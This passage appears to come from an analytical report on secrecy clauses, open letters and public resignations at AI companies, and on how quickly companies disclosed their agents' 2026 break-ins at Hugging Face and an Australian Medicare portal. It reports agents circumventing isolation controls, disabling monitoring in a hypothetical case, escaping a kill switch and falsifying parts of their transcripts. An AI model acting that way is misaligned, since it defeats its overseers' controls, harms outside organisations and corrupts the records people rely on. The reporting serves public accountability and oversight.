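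The rule protects only reports about securities law, which seriously limits its use for AI safety. Ines, the tester in the invented case earlier, found a model that sometimes switched off its own monitoring. The rule would cover her report to the SEC only if it pointed to a securities violation, for example because the company had assured investors that its monitoring was reliable. She might be able to frame her concern that way, but securities law is an odd route for a warning about a dangerous model.

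The SEC announced no charges over the complaint in the months that followed. It rarely confirms investigations, so it may have rejected the complaint, never reviewed it, or investigated it without saying so.

### The clause at Google DeepMind

Complaints about secrecy at DeepMind predate the 2026 dispute. Matt Whaley, a union officer, told Fortune (2022) that he had handled a sexual harassment case there that was worse than the one then in the news, but that non-disclosure agreements barred him from saying more. The clause that became public in 2026 covered opinions as well as secrets.

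On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She added, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life" (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). She was concerned about existing military contracts, not a future AI turning on humanity (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies.

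The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, published the clause, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote on X that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He had already objected in a formal protected disclosure to the company in September, but by his account nothing changed.

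Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. Two of them spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*, which reviewed a contract and published its story on 3 November. According to NDTV, one argued that the public deserves to know about such a consequential technology and often learns of its harms only when staff speak out.

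Google made two concessions. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently updated its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement ends when they leave. New staff still may not disparage the company while they work there, and existing contracts did not change. The spokesperson added that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Google also pointed to its channels for raising concerns and its policies against retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

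The main terms and responses compare like this:

| | OpenAI's exit papers, 2024 | Google DeepMind's clause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | During employment or at its start |
| How long the ban lasted | For life | For life |
| Known penalty | Loss of vested equity | No specific one in published accounts |
| Secrecy | Leavers could not mention the agreement | No such term in published accounts |
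| Company's response | Altman promised not to cancel equity over a refusal to sign | Promise not to enforce against leavers; change for new hires only |

### What section 43J covers

Kirsch's complaint about the missing exception matters less in Britain than it would in most American states. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure, so the exception applies even though Google left it out of the contract.

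Under British law, a protected disclosure must contain information. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed failures, which include crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. A danger to someone's safety can qualify even if no one has broken a rule, so British law is wider on this point than the Californian law on reporting violations. Workers have to meet stricter conditions to go to the press than to take a concern to their employer or the appropriate regulator.

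Suppose Ines worked in London under the DeepMind clause and has since left. If she gives a regulator her evidence that the company is widening access to a model that disables its monitoring, and reasonably believes that this endangers people, she has a good case that section 43J voids the ban. If she gives the same evidence to a newspaper, she has to satisfy the stricter conditions as well. If she tells a radio presenter that her old employer cares more about winning than about safety, she has probably disclosed no information, only an opinion, and section 43J doesn't void a ban on expressing opinions.

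Much of what former employees want to say is closer to Liguori's radio interview with the BBC, in which she said that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there. She was describing her own feelings about contracts that the company was openly defending. She could try to argue that the contracts endanger lives, but a tribunal might not accept that a general objection to them meets the test. Section 43J alone would not settle whether a lifelong ban on criticism is enforceable, because a court might refuse to enforce it for some other reason.

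Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can fine a company for using an obstructive contract, as it did with KBR. Britain's section 43J cancels the unlawful part of the term but doesn't fine the employer for writing it. A British employer can therefore impose a sweeping ban without risking a fine under the section, and still benefit when workers don't know that part of the ban is void.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

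One DeepMind employee, who doubted that Google could enforce the ban, told *The Washington Post*, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, also reports doubts about whether Google would or legally could use the clause, but writes that it seemed to be scaring workers anyway.

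The employee infers a motive too quickly. Companies copy clauses from old templates, and a lawyer who drafts one broadly may only be trying to cover every case. But a clause can intimidate people even if nobody intended it to.

One reason is that people only find out whether a clause is enforceable at the end of a lawsuit. A former engineer has to decide whether to publish an article before any judge has looked at the clause. Say she puts the chance that Google sues her at 2%, and the cost of defending herself at £150,000. The expected cost is £3,000, even if she is certain to win. That isn't much for a well-paid engineer, but she may earn nothing from the article, and being sued would mean a very bad year, a risk she can avoid by not writing it.

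She also can't easily tell which of her sentences the law protects. An article that mixes test results with anger at management contains both protected and unprotected sentences. A cautious lawyer would advise her to cut anything doubtful, and she might reasonably cut the part the public most needed to read.

Employees can also infer from the clause how their employer regards criticism. Someone who hopes to work with Google again, or at a firm that depends on it, may stay quiet even without fearing a lawsuit. Liguori described this broader kind of fear. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she told the BBC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

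There is some evidence that the DeepMind clause had a chilling effect, but it is limited. Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak out because of their contracts, and the two employees who talked to *The Washington Post* withheld their names. However, employees who criticise their employer in the press usually withhold their names even without a lifelong clause, because they can lose their jobs. Liguori and Kirsch both broke the ban openly. Nobody knows how many others it stopped, because those people haven't come forward.

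OpenAI's contract gave people much stronger grounds for fear than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI could cancel Kokotajlo's units itself and leave him to sue, whereas Google, as far as the published accounts show, would have had to start the case against its employees. This matters a great deal because the person who has to sue bears the costs and the delay, and Kokotajlo had less money than OpenAI.

### A promise is easier to withdraw than a deletion

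Current DeepMind staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts, but the company had not agreed when the *Post*'s story appeared. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, treats deletion as the central issue in the conflict, because an employer's assurance that it doesn't intend to use a provision doesn't remove it from the contract.

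The promise makes a lawsuit less likely, and English courts can sometimes hold a company to an assurance that someone has relied on. In the example above, the engineer might lower her estimate from 2% to 0.5%, which cuts the expected cost from £3,000 to £750. But if Google sued, she would have to produce the assurance in court and argue about what it covered, and she might no longer have access to the internal message where the executive gave it. If Google removed the clause, it would have no contractual ban on criticism to sue over.

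Promises also depend on the people who make them. A lifelong clause lasts for several generations of executives, and a new executive may take a different view. The company could also enforce the clause selectively, ignoring mild complaints and acting on one that does serious damage. Employees leaving OpenAI had faced the same uncertainty. Under the papers they were given, they could lose their equity, though Altman assured them after the fact that nobody ever had.

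Google may have ordinary reasons for hesitating. Amending a contract requires both parties to agree, and amending many takes time and legal work, especially if the wording varies. But a company that has decided never to enforce a clause against people who leave gives up very little by telling each of them so in a signed letter. If Google keeps declining to send such letters, it becomes more likely that somebody there sees some use in the clause. A few weeks of delay in autumn 2026 is not much evidence of that.

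There is also a case for letting companies restrict some criticism. Spider's Web points out that employees who criticise their employer aren't necessarily impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or dislike a lawful decision, and the public will often find it hard to tell. Two sides in a bitter dispute may also sensibly agree to stop attacking each other in exchange for a payment. This supports a narrow clause that the two sides negotiate at the time, for money the employee doesn't already own. It is a much weaker argument for a lifelong ban in a standard contract. A company can use a non-disclosure agreement to protect its secrets and defamation law to answer damaging falsehoods, so such a ban mainly adds protection from honest criticism.

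In an article on 6 November, Breese credited Liguori with helping to force a "U-turn" on gagging former staff. The term fairly describes both the promise to leavers and the new contracts. But the change favours recent arrivals, who can leave and criticise DeepMind without breaching their contracts. A colleague who signed in 2024, and has seen far more of how the company makes decisions, has to rely on the executive's promise.

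## Open letters and public resignations, 2024 to 2026

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit papers, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter asked companies to let staff speak about risks. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI employees, including several chief scientists, signed a letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow the technology down. Other researchers spoke up individually by resigning publicly.

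### The "Right to Warn" letter

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. Staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that may be at fault.

Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Eight had left their companies. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously, although Altman had by then promised not to cancel anyone's equity.

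They asked companies for four things:

- no contracts that ban criticism about risks, and no interference with vested equity because of such criticism;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also take concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

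The letter also proposed that once a company had a good anonymous process for raising concerns, staff would use it before going public. Until then, they should stay free to go public straight away. This would give companies that disliked leaks a reason to build the process.

OpenAI has largely met the request about contracts. It was already saying that it had reversed its exit policy when Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* covered the letter, so the change probably owes more to the press reports in May than to the letter. Google DeepMind took more than two years to partly meet the request, through its promise to leavers and its new terms for new hires.

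OpenAI also had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee that included Altman before the letter appeared, according to the news site The Decoder. A committee that includes the chief executive would do little to reassure an employee worried about his conduct. The signatories wanted a reporting channel that also reached regulators and outside experts, and whose anonymity staff could check for themselves.

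None of these changes protects people who publish confidential information. That protection is the hardest request for a company to accept, because it is difficult to decide when other routes have "failed". Suppose that Ines, the tester in the invented case, tells the board about the model that disables its monitoring, and the board sides with her manager. She and the company may disagree about whether the process failed or just produced a decision she dislikes.

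### A letter the chief executives could support

The signatories of the 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

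The copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three-quarters of all signatories gave their names, compared with only one in five of the current employees who signed "Right to Warn".

Signing was safer this time because the letter did not accuse any employer of wrongdoing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. This gave every company an excuse to carry on. Signing also did not require them to reveal anything confidential. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who later defied Google DeepMind's ban on criticism, signed by name while they still worked there.

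Support from company leaders made signing even safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 people withheld their names. Some may have worried more about a future employer, a visa or online abuse than about their current manager.

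Signing as a group protects people because a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than 330. It also shows them which colleagues share their concerns. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, wrote beside his signature that the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An engineer who worries privately may assume she is the only one on her team. Once she and her colleagues have seen each other's names on the list, she can raise the subject in a meeting at less risk to her reputation.

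An employee's signature on an open letter is weaker evidence of her views when her employer supports the letter. Someone who signs against her employer's wishes takes a risk, which suggests that she means it. If she signs alongside her chief executive, she may be just as sincere, but outsiders can't tell. A text that companies help to write will also probably leave out whatever they can't accept.

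In the 70 public comments, some staff went further than OpenAI's statement, which said only that development might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might be urgently needed in the near future.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

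By 2026, resigning in public was a familiar form of protest at frontier AI companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI far smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). When Steven Adler left OpenAI, he warned that AI companies were taking a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

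Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains its basic knowledge from large amounts of data. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentioned what Jacob Coxon had seen in three years at "the lab". But Coxon told Axios that he had spent those years at two companies, and only four months of them at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

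Most of what Coxon wrote was opinion or forecast. His main factual claim, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, was that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. If that's true, they aren't being candid with the public and regulators, who are getting a milder version of what they believe. But he named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim.

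According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and concluded that they had to build the technology themselves.

He revealed no incident or broken rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. This is hard to reconcile with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought that joining the race was itself irresponsible, as his posts suggest.

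Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, whose report appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public arguably learned more from his reply than from the resignation, because he still had his job and his access and was conceding a weakness in his own field. His reply also suggests that Anthropic tolerates some of the open criticism called for in the 2024 letter.

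Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Later that month, Amodei proposed slowing frontier development. The resignation may have added to the pressure, but Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks before it.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

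David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September 2026, and on 3 October *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its preparedness framework, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in *The Indian Express*.

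He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that the discussion should go "deeper than specific rules or new laws", to culture. He also called for new science, before anyone builds more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

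There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because real use exposes faults that tests miss. The nuclear power and aviation industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. Robinson's argument therefore depends on how bad the first serious AI accident could be. He thought an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown. If he is right, a company can't count on learning from its worst mistake, but OpenAI's method looks much better if AI failures stay small enough to fix.

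Robinson cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was already public, and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Outsiders learned more from his account of daily work. He had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy building and testing systems that it had little time for anything fundamental, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. Because he led the writing of the safety reports, his account is useful evidence about how OpenAI prepares its launches, but his description of the culture as "broken" is an opinion.

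OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also pointed to wider work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. These measures are relevant but don't answer his complaint about workload, which OpenAI could address by publishing how many people review each launch and how long they get.

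The essay also set off an online argument about money. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), some readers wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. One joked that the author had earned enough from AI to say what he liked about it.

### What resigners gain and give up

Disclosing shareholdings is sensible, although the figures may not support the cynics. Someone who still holds shares in a company loses money if her criticism damages it. Coxon avoided the question at Anthropic by leaving two months before any of his equity there would vest. Few people can afford to do that, and three years of pay at leading AI companies may have made it easier for him. Leaving early also gave him only four months at Anthropic to describe. Critics who distrust long-serving staff because they are rich, and recent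 arrivals because they have seen little, would accept a warning from almost nobody.

People who resign also lose their access. Robinson can no longer object to a draft safety report or ask a colleague for a test result, and what he knows about OpenAI's models will soon be out of date. He judged that outside pressure would achieve more. That is plausible if his team had no time for reform, but whoever replaces him may be less willing to object.

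Their warnings also tend to be vague. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Hitzig could be specific because the advertising plans were public. If Ines resigned, she could say that her company was careless about monitoring, but she couldn't safely mention the nine runs. Readers couldn't tell whether she was withholding evidence or had none.

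Testimony to a legislature can produce more detail, because lawmakers can ask follow-up questions and call the company to respond. William Saunders, who had signed "Right to Warn", told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. The claim is specific enough that investigators could check it against security records.

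### Whether resigners speak for their colleagues

The number of public resignations is weak evidence of what most staff believe, because people who resign in protest are a self-selected group and contented employees rarely write publicly about their views. If a company had 1,000 researchers, 50 thought it reckless and one in ten of those resigned publicly, the public would hear five warnings. It would also hear five if 500 thought the company reckless and only one in a hundred of them resigned publicly. Playtech reports that some critics claim the departures are part of a coordinated campaign for government intervention, and that the people concerned deny this.

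"Pacing the Frontier" gives a broader sample, but its signatories were also self-selected, and they were answering a different question. An employee can want governments to be able to slow AI down and still think their own company is careful, as Amodei presumably does.

Safety-minded staff have also moved between companies. Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov among the researchers leaving OpenAI that year. All three appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees, along with Leike, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory of the 2024 letter. Their departures fit Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice. Some of OpenAI's best-known critics now work for its rival, and the results of a survey of either company's staff would partly reflect who had already left.

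How much self-selection matters depends on the claim. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Testing that claim about thousands of colleagues would take an anonymous survey by an outsider. Robinson's account of an overworked safety team can be true even if his views are not typical, and a few of his former colleagues or the company's launch schedules could confirm or refute it.

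## How fast companies disclosed their AI agents' break-ins in 2026

During 2026, AI agents being tested at several frontier developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Each developer had to decide when to tell the affected organisation and when to tell the public. Because these cases come with dates, outsiders can judge a company's candour with less guesswork than they can from public resignations, which mostly offer opinions about the company.

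### The dates

An empty cell means that the date or the source of the disclosure is unclear.

| Incident | Happened | Company learned | Told those affected | Public knew | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
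| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | | | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | | | | 5 August | |
| Google | May | | | About 19 September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, told the public five days after the attack on it began. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents and disclosed this a day later. Anthropic's earliest breach did not become public for 91 to 120 days, depending on when in April it happened, and Google's did not for roughly 111 to 141 days.

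Those totals combine the time a company took to notice a break-in with the time it then took to disclose it. Slow detection is a sign of poor monitoring, and candour only comes into question once somebody at the company knows. The table doesn't show when anyone at Anthropic or Google first knew, so their delays could be mostly slow detection or mostly silence.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

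OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, in a post whose title said that it and Hugging Face were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI called its findings preliminary and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. It said its own security team had also discovered the activity internally, but did not say when.

A week later, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a less flattering account, in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for a week, until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI gave more detail on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. On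 26 August, OpenAI conceded in a technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's team could have found the activity on its own but a week late. Someone who read only the July post, though, would probably have overrated OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI did publish the embarrassing details, but 15 to 36 days later. It also updated the July post twice within eight days, disclosing that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and promised to keep notifying the owners of such services directly.

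### The terms of METR's inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study the case: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

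OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, starting on 7 July, and nearly all the data METR reviewed came from those last seven days. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed it and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

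Everything else was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. None of the seven questions covered when OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem or whom they told. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about the agents but helps very little in judging the company's candour.

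The terms caused friction inside OpenAI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had raised concerns that METR wouldn't get enough access. The company allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak, whom it later fired, to work with METR.

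Glaese had a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased model's written reasoning private, since it could help a competitor work out how OpenAI trained the model. But that concern doesn't explain all the limits, because answering a question about which day an engineer first saw an alert would not have exposed a trade secret.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a broad description of the scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where a removal was marked. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred.

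METR also admitted that its judgement calls during drafting and editing were affected by the knowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

### What METR could and couldn't verify

To test whether it had most of the relevant material, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts supported OpenAI's and Hugging Face's statements that the attack ended on 13 July.

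METR relied on OpenAI's word for other points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise, but its staff couldn't pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said the model was a research prototype never meant for release. METR had no mandate to investigate whether the model had still contributed to products indirectly, for example by producing training data for other models. METR also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

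Another weakness was that METR had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It therefore left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes. It didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

METR had called for a bigger investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports its view that a full investigation, including how training had produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents gets. METR was more positive, praising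 OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and considering the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI let investigators in when no law obliged it to, but it also chose the questions.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past tests and training and found an older case. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its internal agents had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The Australian government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported it.

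The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for about the first 55 days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in the Australian government. The government knew for the last 14 days before the public found out.

OpenAI gave notice by emailing an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The email described a "security vulnerability", but it did say that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal files and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. It also offered a briefing. As far as is known, nothing in the email was false, but a company that wanted ministers to hear quickly would have telephoned someone. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Services Australia shares the blame for that delay.

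OpenAI had a better opportunity to disclose the breach on 1 September, when Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. Either he knew and didn't tell Marles, or his staff had gone at least 20 days without telling him that OpenAI had broken into a foreign government's website. He had offered a similar defence over the exit papers in 2024, when he said he hadn't known that they threatened people's equity.

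### The hearing in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough."

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when Kwon was asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had wanted more facts before giving notice. He said the company would in future notify affected organisations immediately, even if it didn't fully understand what had happened.

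As an example, Kwon said that in the week before the hearing OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitored its models in real time during tests. The same interval had been 84 days in the Medicare case. This is a large improvement, but only a single case from a period when the company was under heavy scrutiny.

Information Age reports that OpenAI had by then notified over 100 organisations and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may follow. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

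### When waiting is reasonable

Kwon's wish for more facts deserves some sympathy. OpenAI was searching through billions of runs. Suppose the search flags 2,000 suspicious runs, of which only 100 are real intrusions. If the company sends 2,000 warnings at once, recipients will soon stop reading them. First impressions can also be badly wrong. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit because it had more data.

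But a company can say that it isn't sure yet. In July, OpenAI published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, then corrected and extended them later. It could have sent Services Australia a similar message in August. OpenAI may have been quicker in July because Hugging Face had already gone public, so silence would have gained it little.

Companies also delay disclosure so that a weakness can be fixed before criminals read about it. This is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the system's owner, who has to make the repair. The need for a repair may partly justify the Australian government's 14-day delay, during which Services Australia was confirming and fixing the fault.

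For 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew of a vulnerability in a government website that the government didn't know about. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that AI has cut the usual time between someone finding a vulnerability and someone exploiting it to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that figure is right, the delay was about 70 times as long as attackers usually need, but Burke was arguing for new laws. There is no public sign that anyone else used this vulnerability, though OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in August.

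Late notice also makes a company's account harder to check, since the victim may have overwritten its logs by the time it learns of the breach. It also delays other developers' searches for the same fault. Anthropic began its large transcript search after the news about Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught and announced the June breach in June, its competitors might have started looking a month earlier.

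### Reporting deadlines in California and the EU

From outside, a company that is still checking facts looks much like one that hopes nobody will find out. A legal deadline makes the distinction matter less. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, summarise the main ones:

| Rule | Deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services |
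| California's SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

It is doubtful whether SB 53 covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out most of the incidents listed in the law. The closest fit is the provision on a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet", and METR found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI could argue that getting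 round a control isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it. Under the statute, the behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The statute exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exemption would probably not apply because this test measured hacking ability.

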